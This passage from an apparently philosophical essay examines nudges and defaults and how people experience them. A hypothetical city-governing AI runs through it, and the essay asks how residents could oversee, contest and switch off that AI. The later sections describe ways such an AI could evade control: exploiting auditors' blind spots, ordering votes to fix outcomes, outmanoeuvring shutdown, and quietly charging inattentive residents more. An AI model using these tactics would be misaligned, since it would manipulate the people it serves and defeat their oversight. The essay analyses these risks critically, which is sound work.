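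Michaelsen and colleagues looked for a similar group of unhappy people in their own experiments and found none. In the charity experiment, people who donated felt more autonomous than people who kept the money, whichever default they had. Under the opt-out rule, the donors were the ones who had left the default in place, so people who keep a default do not always feel less in control. This may be because everyone in that experiment had to look at a form and submit it, which makes keeping the default a kind of decision. In the Netherlands, a person could end up on the register by doing nothing, and the city's green tariff works the same way.

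The Dutch figures do not prove that the default lowered anyone's autonomy. People chose their own groups, so those who didn't respond may have felt less in control of the subject before any letter arrived. One of the statements was "I deliberated this decision", and people who never made a decision would be right to disagree. Those who didn't respond were also less satisfied than any other group and felt less competent to decide, which is not what one would expect if they were happy to avoid a difficult question.

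The survey may also understate the problem. About 80 per cent of participants said they had registered before the law changed, compared with about half of adults overall, so people who avoid thinking about organ donation were probably less likely to take part.

### Approval and resentment

People can also feel fully able to choose under a default and still resent whoever set it. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, studied this among university students in Germany, Israel and the United States. One experiment described a savings account with an attractive interest rate that locked money away for ten years. Employees would pay in 8 per cent of their salary unless they opted out.

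When the government required employers to enrol people in the savings plan by default, 53 per cent of the German students, 42 per cent of the Americans and 28 per cent of the Israelis took a negative view. Many of them did not object to the plan itself. Among students who said they would join voluntarily, 59 per cent of the Germans, 42 per cent of the Americans and 26 per cent of the Israelis still disliked the government enrolling people automatically.

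Some students said they would leave the plan because the government was behind it. Psychologists call this reactance, a tendency to resist pressure by doing the opposite. With no government involvement, 74 to 79 per cent of students in each country would have joined. With automatic enrolment, only 42 to 55 per cent of the Germans, 60 to 65 per cent of the Americans and 68 to 70 per cent of the Israelis would have stayed in.

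On these figures, a default would work less well than asking people to choose. But in the charity experiment, where people had real money, they gave more under a default than under active choice. People may threaten to rebel more often than they do. However, the charity default came from researchers raising money for hurricane victims, and more people might actually resist a government's savings scheme.

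Arad and Rubinstein also separated the aim of a policy from its method. They described a government that wanted people to eat less unhealthy food and required workplace cafeterias to play background music that would unconsciously influence what people ate. At most 4 per cent of students in any country disagreed with the aim, but between 31 and 45 per cent disliked the music. Between 55 and 67 per cent preferred green labels on healthy dishes even if the labels worked less well, a preference that someone judging the policy only by its results would have no reason to share.

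The students' main worries were manipulation and that the government would go on to steer choices people disagree about. In the United States, personal responsibility was a bigger concern than manipulation. People can approve of a policy and still have a fairly serious objection to it. Even among students who did not oppose the music, about half thought it inappropriate for a government to influence people without their knowledge.

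People's reactions also depend on who is steering them. When employers chose the music themselves, the share of students who disliked it fell from 45 to 18 per cent in Israel, from 31 to 14 per cent in the United States and from 35 to 25 per cent in Germany. Arad and Rubinstein also cite David Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that Americans' support for a nudge depended largely on which party proposed it and whose political agenda it served.

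Surveys find that majorities support most common nudges in most of the countries surveyed. William Hagman and colleagues found that people in Sweden and the United States generally accepted nudges, but a majority also considered them intrusive. Opt-out defaults get less support than many other nudges, particularly when they cost people money. People see a default as a greater threat to their freedom than a recommendation to do the same thing, but a smaller threat than a mandate.

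*Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* (Michaelsen, 2021) reports that people who had just chosen under a default considered it fair, but less fair than having no nudge. When people found out about the default only after choosing, they thought worse of whoever had set it. If a council hopes nobody will notice that the green tariff is the default, residents who find out later could therefore think worse of the council.

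In *How Do People Evaluate Default Nudges?*, Michaelsen and Sunstein (2023) conclude that people do not object to defaults they are clear about. This fairly describes the choice experiments, in which the defaults mostly served popular causes and cost people very little. It is too strong for the German students, who knew exactly what the savings default was and mostly disliked it.

Most of the city's residents would probably accept the common green default, because its aim is popular and an elected council backs it. The personalised default would be harder to defend to them, because anyone who learned how the AI set the prices would have reason to worry about manipulation, as so many students did.

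### When an AI does the steering

Researchers know much less about how people feel when an AI influences their choices. Talypova, Vesic and colleagues began to study this in *Decomposing Autonomy* (CHI 2026). They used Berlin's distinction between positive and negative liberty, and asked 194 people about imaginary situations in which an AI managed communication to help someone get work done.

People who felt that the AI would help them govern themselves were more willing to use it. Those who felt free from interference had a stronger sense of agency but were no more willing to use the AI, and if anything slightly less. Dinara Talypova says in *Human autonomy and AI*, an article from her university, IT:U in Austria, that people are ready to give up some choices if they feel this will help them achieve their goals.

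Philipp Wintersberger, who also worked on the study, gives the example of a virtual secretary that gives him some peace by telling callers he is unavailable, so a caller has to persuade it that the matter is urgent. IT:U reports that he expects the caller's reaction to depend on whether the caller also values peace of mind. Similarly, a resident who cares about clean air might happily give up driving down certain streets, while a neighbour with different priorities might resent the closure. Their reactions would not settle whether the AI had the right to close the street.

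Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, surveyed 297 people about AI applications they already used. The more independently an application seemed to act, the more people felt that it threatened their freedom. But people also felt that such applications were better tailored to them, which offset the bad impression. If people respond to a city's AI in the same way, personalisation could make them more comfortable with the AI even where it gives the AI more power to exploit them.

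What people mind may also depend on the task. *Perceived loss of autonomy and personal control* (2026) reports that perceived loss of autonomy was more prominent when technology took over activities that people find meaningful, such as shopping, while perceived loss of control had more influence for practical tasks such as driving. A questionnaire only about autonomy might therefore miss what residents dislike about an AI that manages their journeys.

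No study seems to have tested how people feel when an AI changes defaults, prices and surroundings across a whole society. The Dutch law comes closest in scale, but a government introduced it, it changed a single default, and people got letters about it. An AI could change hundreds of things without telling anyone. People might feel in control of each choice and still feel that they had little say in how they lived, and an experiment that uses a single form can't detect that.

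A council could find out more by introducing the green tariff one district at a time, in random order, and asking the same residents about their autonomy before and after. The random order would help the council separate the tariff's effects from differences between residents. The council would also have to try to reach people who ignore surveys, since they are likely to ignore tariffs too.

### Does feeling autonomous show that one is?

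Suppose the council did this and residents reported feeling as autonomous as ever. Defenders of nudging would have good reasons to take those reports seriously. They already rely on people's own judgement of whether a nudge leaves them better off, and it would be odd to trust that judgement about welfare but not about autonomy. On Christman's account, too, a person's autonomy depends partly on how she feels about her desires when she reflects on them.

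Michaelsen and colleagues add that some of their participants knew about the default, understood its likely effect, had real money at stake and still felt in control. To insist that these people were mistaken may be to hold them to a standard that few everyday choices would meet. For example, shoppers buy things because of where the shop put them, and hardly anyone concludes that those shoppers have lost their autonomy.

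Felt autonomy is also worth protecting for its own sake. Wachner and colleagues cite research linking it to physical and mental health. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people's welfare depends partly on how a government gets its results, so resentment counts against even a policy that leaves everyone richer or healthier.

However, people tend to think of their actions as their own unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. Michaelsen and colleagues call this an "autonomy bias" and accept that it could explain why participants' autonomy ratings were so high in every group. If it does, a high rating would be weak evidence of how the person came to choose.

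An average can hide a loss of felt control among the people a default sways. In the charity experiment, the opt-out default raised the share of people donating from 35.5 per cent under active choice to 44.4 per cent, so it must have changed the decisions of at least 9 people in every 100. If each of those nine had felt two points less in control on the nine-point scale, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.18, which an experiment with about 400 people in each group could easily miss. The unchanged average is good evidence that most people were content, but weak evidence about the minority whom the default swayed.

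The people whom the default swayed may also have been content. Like Hausman's 700 undecided households, they may have been ready to regard either choice as their own, or they may not have realised that the default had influenced them. The ratings would look the same in both cases, but only the second would trouble a critic of nudging.

Manipulation is even harder to detect by asking people, because it often works best when they don't notice it. A skilled fraudster's victim may feel completely in control while signing the contract. And if Pettit is right that people can be dominated without noticing, every resident could report being content in a survey even though an AI could cut off their electricity at will.

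How much we can learn from people's reports also depends on which component of autonomy they concern. A resident is probably the best judge of whether she endorses her own values, although someone else may have shaped them. She is a worse judge of her competence, since people can overestimate how well they reason or how much an assistant is helping them. She can say whether she has enough options only if she knows what the AI has removed. Her feelings are little evidence of whether anyone has unchecked power over her, because that depends on laws, institutions and what the AI is able to do.

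Some definitions of autonomy barely involve feelings. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss people who use AI to help them decide, and treat their autonomy as a capacity they could gradually lose without feeling any different. Sunstein argues in *Autonomy by Default* that a default compromises autonomy when it takes away certain rights or interests without a person's explicit consent. By that test, the important question about the Dutch register is whether people have such a right over their organs after death, even if everyone who ignored the letters felt fine.

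Feeling less autonomous does not prove a loss of autonomy either. The students who resented the savings plan would have kept all their options, and many would have chosen the plan themselves. They may have been right to object to the government's method, but that is different from being unable to govern their own lives.

People's reports are more useful when they know how they were influenced. Asked whether he chose his electricity tariff freely, the neighbour might well say yes. If he then learns that he pays more because he ignores his post, he will probably answer differently, and that answer is better evidence. The experiments did tell people how the defaults influenced them, but those defaults supported good causes and treated everyone alike, so no participant learned of being singled out for inattention.

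Michaelsen and colleagues recommend that policymakers routinely measure how people experience their choices when testing a new policy. This is sensible for a council that runs an occasional survey, but it would be risky to make the scores a target for the AI. The AI could raise them by giving people better options, by making its influence harder to notice, or by adding a button that let residents "confirm" a tariff they had never compared with any other. The scores would become weaker evidence of autonomy as the AI put more effort into making people feel autonomous.

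## Whether people can see, resist and undo a change in their circumstances

Sunstein's defence of the green tariff depends partly on whether households feel free. It also assumes that those who don't want the tariff will notice and refuse it. Researchers can test much of this assumption, because they have spent decades measuring how often people opt out of defaults that others set.

### How much a default changes

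*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from studies comparing opt-out with opt-in rules, covering 73,675 people. Where people faced a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out rule raised the share who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points on average. If the rule had the same effect on the green tariff, about 27,000 more of the city's 100,000 households would end up on the tariff than under an opt-in rule. But the results varied widely. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and in two, fewer people ended up with the option when it was the default. Choosing a green tariff is both a consumer choice, where defaults had stronger effects, and an environmental choice, where they had weaker ones.

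These averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a large collection of studies of all kinds of nudges, and the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and it was no longer clear whether there was any effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked for this bias in their default studies. They found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warned that such tests can mislead when results vary so much.

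A council can't predict what its own default will do from an average over so many different nudges. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that combining such different nudges makes both the original average and the corrected one meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects that the average does not give the effect of any particular nudge.

Large trials with complete records are more informative. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such measures for governments. Their nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Defaults can have a much larger effect. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes a randomised trial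 among employees in Afghanistan, in which automatic enrolment in a savings account raised participation by 40 points, about as much as if the employer had added 50 cents to every dollar saved.

### How long the effect lasts

A default might matter less over time, as people make their own choices. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tested this at nine American firms that had introduced automatic pension saving. Some firms enrolled new staff by default, some raised contributions automatically over time, and some did both. The researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

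Automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases seemed to raise saving by 2.6 per cent of income in an estimate based only on first-year contributions and the assumption that 85 per cent of employees would accept the increases. The gain was 0.6 per cent when the estimate followed what people actually did. Employees without automatic enrolment had joined by themselves and raised their contributions faster. Many people changed jobs and withdrew 42 per cent of the money in their accounts when they did. The automatic increases were also less popular than earlier research had suggested. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third.

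Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) found a similar pattern in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. After 12 months, automatic enrolment had clearly raised saving, but by 36 months the average gain was modest.

This is fairly good news for anyone who relies on opt-outs, since it shows that many people eventually undo or overtake a default. But the delay can be expensive. If the neighbour who pays an extra $15 a month for green electricity takes three years to leave, he won't get back the extra $540 he has paid.

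Choukhmane's model fits the evidence if people act as though changing their pension contribution cost them about $250, even though nobody charges them. If residents treated their electricity the same way, the woman who pays an extra $2 a month would take more than ten years to lose $250 by staying, and her neighbour about 17 months. A one-minute opt-out may therefore put people off much more than its length suggests.

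Refusing can also cost people money. In Britain, opt-outs barely rose as the minimum default pension contribution went from 2 to 8 per cent of income. But Choi and colleagues point out that opting out also became more costly over the same period, because the employer's contribution that people gave up rose from 1 to 3 per cent.

### Why people stay

Psychologists usually attribute the effect of defaults to effort, implied recommendation and reference points. Effort is the most obvious, since anyone leaving a default has to find the form and, more tiringly, work out which option is better. Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that the Afghan employees kept the default largely because of present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

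A resident may also take the default as advice, assuming that the city picked the green tariff because it suits most people. And once she has the green tariff, she compares the others with it. Leaving it then feels like giving up clean electricity to save a few dollars, whereas someone on the old tariff would see the same difference as paying extra. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so both have a reason to keep the tariff they have. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when they seemed to carry a recommendation or to represent the status quo. A council that shortens its form makes switching easier but doesn't address these other two causes.

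A default can even change what an option means. In 2012, the psychologists Shai Davidai, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross asked Americans to compare organ donation with other good deeds. Participants considered donating under an opt-in rule roughly comparable to leaving half of one's wealth to charity, but they placed donating under an opt-out rule between letting someone go ahead in a queue and volunteering some time to help the poor. They also thought worse of people who refused under an opt-out rule than of people who hadn't signed up under an opt-in rule. In the same way, a household that leaves the green tariff may look selfish to its neighbours, although they wouldn't have thought so if it had never joined. Opting out takes no longer than before, but it now damages the household's reputation.

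### Does resisting a nudge require noticing it?

Many philosophers think that people can refuse a nudge only if they can see it. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, reconstruct the argument in roughly these steps:

1. It is wrong to use a nudge that people cannot easily resist.
2. People cannot easily resist a nudge unless they can easily become aware of it.
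3. They cannot easily become aware of it unless it is transparent.
4. It is therefore wrong to use a nudge that is not transparent.

De Marco and Douglas reject the second step. They imagine a chief executive who wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. He does not know that anyone arranged the shelves to influence him, yet he seems to have resisted the nudge easily.

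One might object that Jacob felt no temptation, so he had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add the case of Liliana, who is on a diet. The snacks tempt her, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on. She doesn't know about the executive's plan either. A critic could insist that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this kind of resistance hardly matters morally if Liliana can easily eat what she wants.

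Jacob and Liliana, however, have settled aims and are standing in front of the food. De Marco and Douglas distinguish facts about the setting, such as which food is at eye level, from facts about how the setting affects people and who arranged it. Jacob doesn't need to know how the setting affects people or who arranged it, but he has to know that there is healthy food to choose. The neighbour who never opens his post can't do what Jacob did, because he doesn't know that he is on a green tariff or that there are other tariffs, and so never faces the choice. De Marco and Douglas limit their argument to individual nudges aimed at individual people and say that policies for whole populations raise further issues.

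The philosopher Luc Bovens asked how specific transparency about nudges has to be. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) explains that a government can be open about a type of nudge, for example by announcing that it uses defaults. Openness about each token, or particular instance, is more demanding, because a watchful person must be able to recognise every nudge when she meets it. Bovens thought openness about types was not enough, since a government that admitted to using subliminal messages would still be wrong to use them.

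The council could be open about the type of change by posting a notice on its website that an AI sets some defaults. To be open about each token, or individual instance, it could add a line to every household's bill about that household's own default.

Few people would check every default an AI changed, even if each one were easy to notice and refuse. If the AI changed 300 defaults a year, a resident who spent two minutes on each notice would need ten hours a year to keep up.

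### What happens when people are told

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining 23 publications, with nearly 16,000 participants, in which researchers told only some participants about a nudge. Those who knew about the nudge followed it slightly more often, by 0.12 standard deviations. This increase may not be real, because it disappeared under some corrections for publication bias, though it grew under another, and it did not appear in a separate analysis of studies that included a group without any nudge. Some of the messages telling people about the nudge also asked them to help the researchers, which may have made them more willing to comply.

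There is little evidence that telling people about a default weakens its effect. But 88 per cent of the results concerned defaults and only two came from field studies, so we can conclude little from them about other nudges or about choices with serious consequences.

Defenders of nudging welcome such findings because they suggest that a government can be honest about a nudge without losing its benefits. The findings are less reassuring for anyone who thought disclosure would help people resist. Ivanković and Engelen offer two explanations for why a nudge might work just as well after disclosure. People may approve of its aim, or they may find it hard to resist even when they know about it. The council couldn't learn which explanation was right by counting how many residents stayed on the green tariff.

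Disclosing a default can also make it harder to refuse. De Marco and Douglas suggest that employees might take an announcement about their pension plan as expert advice. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) describes studies in which people imagined choosing university courses. A default selection influenced them more when they learned that the university administration had set it.

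Getting people to think about the alternatives does seem to weaken defaults. De Ridder and colleagues report that defaults have less effect when people first say what they want, and that listing the good points of the other option can remove the effect entirely. A council that wanted households to make up their own minds could ask what mattered to them in a tariff before telling them which one they had.

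### Who is easiest to sway

De Ridder and colleagues reviewed research on what makes people susceptible to nudges. Most studies found that nudges worked about equally well whether or not people were tired, hurried or distracted, although critics often assume that nudges work best on people who aren't thinking carefully. People's existing preferences mattered more, and those with weak or conflicting preferences were the easiest to sway. A default that put part of people's tax refunds into savings had no effect on those who had already planned how to spend the money. A default that encouraged hotel guests to reuse their towels had less effect on keen environmentalists, who would have reused them anyway.

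De Ridder and colleagues cite a field study in which default electricity contracts led poorer households to pay more than they would have wanted to, so their conclusion that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want is too strong. Most of the relevant studies they found suggest that people with low incomes or little education are more likely to keep defaults that affect their finances. These people may know less about the subject, find the choice more complicated or be more inclined to treat the default as advice. The city should take this seriously, because the households most likely to stay on an expensive green tariff may be the ones least able to afford it.

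The average strength of a default is therefore a poor measure of how easy it is to refuse. Suppose the green default keeps 27 households in every 100 on a tariff they would not have asked for. Twenty of them may not care which tariff they have, while the other seven would leave if they understood what they were paying. The default is then hard to refuse for the seven households that would want to leave, even though the other twenty could refuse it easily.

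Dung argues that some objections to nudges are just as strong when the nudges have little effect. If it is wrong for a government to steer people secretly, it is still wrong when few of them respond, and there is then less benefit to weigh against the wrong.

### Changes that nobody can decline

A default at least comes with an opt-out. Most of the AI's other measures do not, although they are much easier to notice.

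| Measure | Will residents notice it? | Can one resident decline it? | Can the city undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Green default | If they read their bills | Yes, in a minute | Yes, with the next bill |
| (b) Congestion charge | Yes | Only by staying out of the centre | Yes, though some people will have sold their cars |
| (c) Street closures | Yes | No | Quickly if it used barriers, slowly if it rebuilt the street |
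| (d) New tram | Yes | She need not ride it, but may lose her bus | Only at great expense |
| (e) Personalised default | They may see the price but not the reason for it | Yes, if she finds out | It can reset the prices, but the AI may keep what it has learned |

A driver who meets a barrier cannot opt out of it. The tram can leave people who rely on the old bus in the same position. Suppose the bus needs 400 passengers a day to keep running and has 600. If 250 of them switch to the tram, the remaining 350 lose their bus. They have no way to refuse this result, even though the people who switched only took up a new option.

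Reversing a policy may not bring back what it replaced. Ten years after the AI closes a street to cars, the hardware shop that relied on customers who drove may be gone, and families may have moved in because their children can play outside. Reopening the street would not bring back the shop, and the children would lose their place to play. The closure therefore becomes harder to undo, and undoing it becomes harder to justify. Similarly, ending the AI's monthly payments might not give the warehouse worker her old job back.

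Norms are harder still to reverse, because no authority can repeal them. If driving becomes rare, a parent who takes her child to school by car may find that other parents disapprove. She can still drive, but the council can't remove their disapproval by lifting the congestion charge. A change in norms is also hard to notice, since it has no starting date and nobody announces it. The research on organ donation suggests that a default can begin to shift a norm even while everyone can still opt out.

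An AI may still be justified in making some changes of this kind. Residents can't each choose whether their street has cars or how clean its air is, so requiring every resident's consent would let any one of them block a change for everyone else. But because residents can't opt out individually, as they can with a tariff, their protection has to come from having a say in the decision.

### Coming to like what one was given

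An AI might also defend a change by pointing out that residents later approved of it. Most people in Stockholm, for example, opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one in 2006, but within about five years a clear majority supported it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains why such approval can mislead. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they adjust to what is available without the person choosing or noticing the change. A resident who deliberately learns to enjoy cycling after her street closes is different, because she chose to change what she likes. Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in severe poverty may say they are content because they have learned to expect very little. This is one of his reasons for the capability approach.

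Residents who approve of a street closure five years after it happened may have discovered that they like the quiet. Or they may have given up hope of driving there again, or forgotten how convenient driving there was. A survey could show rising approval even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose 40 of a street's 100 residents support the closure and 60 oppose it. If 25 opponents move away and 25 people who want a quiet street replace them, support rises to 65 per cent.

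Consent also has to come before a change, or at least while people can still refuse it. Later approval is weak evidence that they would have consented, because the change may have produced that approval, as with Hausman's undecided households. But it shouldn't be ignored completely, because people learn things by living with a change that they could not have learned from a description. Drivers who prefer the old streets have also adapted to what they were given, so a council that discounted only new preferences would unfairly favour the status quo.

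One test is whether people still prefer the new arrangement when they can have the old one back. Stockholm came close to running this test when it tried a congestion charge for about seven months, removed it, and then let residents vote on whether to bring it back. A narrow majority in the city voted yes. But many surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most of their voters said no, so the answer depended partly on who got to vote.

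Another test is whether people would have been just as happy with the opposite policy. Suppose the AI predicts that, after five years with either a car-free centre or one built around cars, 80 per cent of residents would like what they had. Their future approval then gives the AI no reason to choose one over the other. If the council rewarded the AI for later satisfaction, it would score well by choosing whatever people got used to fastest, especially if they had nothing to compare it with.

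The city could learn more by keeping the alternatives available while residents decide. It could use removable barriers for the first year, suspend the congestion charge before a vote and keep the old bus running beside the tram. It could also ask households on the green tariff to choose again after a year, with no option already selected. Some residents would still be outvoted on the street changes, but they would have voted while the old arrangement was still possible.

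## What control over an AI would be enough

A vote on the city's streets protects residents only if the AI has to accept the result. Critics of nudging similarly worried that governments would gain a power over citizens too subtle for anyone to check. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, replies that steering people is compatible with their freedom if it is suitably transparent and under democratic control.

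Schmidt uses Pettit's theory and calls domination "alien control". On this view, it is not enough that people can opt out of a default or that the default serves their aims, because they may still have no say over whoever set it.

### Schmidt's two conditions

Steering is transparent enough only if a watchful person can discover, with reasonable effort, that a nudge is affecting her and what it is for. The government must also explain the nudge before and after introducing it, so that people can keep challenging it. Schmidt thinks this is realistic because citizens already live with policies that are much harder to understand. A shopper in the European Union would struggle to work out how farm subsidies, tariffs and regulations affect which vegetables she can buy, but she can easily understand a switch from opt-in to opt-out.

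Democratic control has three parts, which Schmidt takes from Pettit. Citizens must have influence over what the government does, that influence must push policy in a direction they favour and not just disrupt it, and they must share it equally. Elections are not enough for this, so Schmidt adds courts, regulators and organisations that watch the government on other people's behalf.

A citizen doesn't have to supervise everything herself. Pettit compares her to a rider, who steers by pulling the reins but is still in control when she lets the horse wander, as long as it would turn if she pulled.

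The Dutch organ donation law does fairly well by these standards. The upper house passed it in 2018 by only 38 votes to 36, so many people had reason to feel outvoted. But as Schmidt points out, residents who never answer the government's letters are notified once they are on the register and can leave it at any time. Relatives can block a donation if they have reason to believe the dead person objected or never read the letters.

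Schmidt goes further and argues that public steering can give people more control than they have now. Companies already steer them with lax privacy settings, misleading food packaging and gym contracts that exploit New Year optimism. A government could require stricter privacy defaults or put traffic-light labels on food. Similarly, switching off the city's AI would not free residents from steering if companies' AIs still set their defaults. That is a reason to want a public AI, provided residents control it.

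### When the AI is more capable than its overseers

Schmidt wrote about officials whose plans other people could understand. A superintelligent official would still meet part of the transparency condition, because anyone can see a barrier across a road or read a line on a bill. But residents would find it much harder to check the AI's reasons. Few people understand drug regulation either, but independent experts do, and they can object. If an AI outperformed all the experts, there might be none who understood its plans.

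Spot checks are much less effective when auditors struggle to recognise bad changes. Suppose the AI changes 300 defaults a year and 30 of the changes are bad for residents. Auditors who examine 30 changes at random, and recognise every bad one they see, have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the changes are so intricate that auditors recognise only one bad change in five, the chance falls to about 46 per cent. An AI with bad aims could lower it further by learning which problems the auditors miss.

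Democratic control has a weakness too, even if the AI never lies and every resident has an equal vote. Suppose there are three plans for the centre: close the streets, charge drivers, or leave things alone. Three equal groups of residents rank them differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Close | Charge | Leave alone |
| Group 2 | Charge | Leave alone | Close |
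| Group 3 | Leave alone | Close | Charge |

Two-thirds of residents prefer closing to charging, two-thirds prefer charging to leaving things alone, and two-thirds prefer leaving things alone to closing. If the city votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins. An AI that knew the rankings could therefore choose the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, even though residents would have equal influence in each vote.

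Human politicians can do this too, though they seldom know everyone's preferences so precisely. The city could reduce the danger by having residents or their representatives decide what to vote on and in what order.

### Consent and exit

Asking each resident to agree to the AI's rule, and letting anyone who disagrees leave, would not avoid these difficulties, because Schmidt distinguishes consenting to a power from controlling it. If the man who gave his friend the key to his drinks cabinet could never get it back, he would have consented to his friend's power but would no longer control it. A resident who clicked "accept" when the AI took over the city would be in the same position.

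Leaving is also a poor way to influence whoever does the steering. Schmidt makes this point about consumers. When someone takes her business elsewhere, the company doesn't learn whether she disliked the price, the product or the marketing, and it may respond with more aggressive marketing. She may also not notice a nudge she would object to. A nudge that works increases sales, so the company profits from it.

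All three problems apply to people who move out of the city, and moving is far harder than changing shops. People who leave also can no longer vote there, so if the AI's strongest critics go first, those who stay have less chance of changing anything.

Consent still matters for choices that affect only one household. A resident can sensibly decide for herself whether an AI may pick her tariff, and Schmidt notes that some personalised nudges let people choose which default will apply to them. Individual consent cannot settle the street closures, because they affect everyone on the street.

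### Contesting decisions

A right to challenge particular decisions helps people who don't want to leave. But on its own it would do little for the neighbour who pays an extra $15 a month because he ignores his post. He sees only his own bill, which doesn't look suspicious.

Pettit proposes, and Schmidt agrees, that organisations should specialise, one in consumer affairs, another in health policy, another in women's rights. A consumer group could collect bills from 2,000 households, notice that people who never reply to letters pay more, and take the council to court. The neighbour would benefit even though he did nothing. The group would need access to the data and the court would need the power to change the tariff, and the AI should not be able to withhold either.

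The group might use its own AI to investigate the city's. This would narrow the gap in ability, but a balance of power between AIs would not by itself make residents free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example Schmidt used in 2018, in which two equally skilled gunslingers meet where there is no law. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other because each could kill the other at will. Two evenly matched AIs might restrain each other in the same way while residents controlled neither.

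Challenges also tend to come late. A court can order a refund for the neighbour, but it can't easily bring back a hardware shop that closed years ago.

### Authorising the AI together

People can collectively authorise a change before it happens, including changes that no individual could decide on alone. The weakness of collective authorisation is that voters usually approve aims and leave the means to someone else. When residents voted for "cleaner air", they did not approve a tariff that charges inattentive people more. A narrower mandate could list the kinds of measure the AI may use, cap the cost to any household, and require a new vote for anything hard to reverse.

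A mandate can also outlast the support for it, so the choice of default may matter as much here as it does for electricity. If the mandate continues until the council ends it, inertia helps keep it in place, just as it keeps households on the green tariff. If it expires after two years unless the council renews it, inertia makes it more likely to lapse, and the AI or its supporters have to make their case again.

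Even a well-drafted mandate may not protect minorities from the majority. A majority could vote every year to close the street that one café depends on. Pettit's requirement that people share influence equally is meant to prevent a group from always losing, but an equal vote alone doesn't ensure this, so the café owner would still need a court.

### Switching it off or replacing it

Sparrow's test is whether people could overthrow the AI, which is the last safeguard. Removing the AI is a blunt remedy, since nobody would shut down a city's transport system over one unfair tariff. The power to remove it is useful mainly as a threat that makes the other safeguards effective. For example, a court order is more effective if the council can replace an AI that ignores it.

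A threat to switch off the AI is believable only if the city can manage without it. If the council has dismissed its traffic engineers and nobody remembers how to run the trams, switching off the AI would hurt residents more than most of the things it might do to them. The council could keep some engineers, buy systems that work with more than one supplier, and run the network without the AI for a day every few months. This would cost money every year and look wasteful until the city needed it.

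People also have to notice that something is wrong and act together. The philosopher Thomas Simpson observes that citizens can check a government without being organised in advance, because some event provokes them into mass protest. If an AI changed everyone's circumstances gradually, and a little differently for each person, there might never be such an event.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the public rules OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets for its models now require them to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down. This support would be very useful, but if the AI could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to switch it off, residents would be relying on its training to make it comply.

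### Does training count as control?

Pettit doubts that self-restraint reduces domination unless it removes the power itself, and Lovett denies that the powerful can reduce domination at all by regulating themselves. An AI trained to respect residents protects them only as long as it keeps behaving as trained.

One reply is that people who live under someone else's power care about that person's character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Melvin Rogers finds this concern in nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart. They wanted laws to restrain white Americans, but they also wanted white Americans to stop regarding black people as inferior, which penalties alone could not achieve. An AI that obeyed every rule but treated residents' objections as obstacles would keep looking for gaps in the rules, and the council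 could never close them all. This is a good reason to want both checks and good character, though Rogers does not suggest that character could replace the checks.

External checks also depend on people's character. When a judge rules against the council, the ruling takes effect because clerks, police officers and engineers are disposed to carry it out. If dispositions didn't count at all, every check would need another check behind it, and nobody could be free.

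Pettit can answer that these dispositions belong to many different people. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each of whom has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is 1 in 1,024. If the city replaces them with ten copies of one AI model that all reason alike, the chance is 1 in 2. Real officials influence one another and copies may differ a little, so the real difference is smaller, but good character is still a weaker safeguard when it all comes from a single training process.

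It also matters how the training works. There are several reasons why an AI might never cut off a household's electricity as a punishment:

- It has no access to the switches.
- The idea never enters into its planning.
- It considers the idea and rejects it.

An AI without access lacks the power to interfere, as long as it cannot get access by other means. An AI that considers interfering and decides against it resembles the kind master. An AI that never considers interfering is a harder case, because Pettit allows that a check can work by putting an option "cognitively off the menu". If training could reliably do this, it might reduce domination even on his view.

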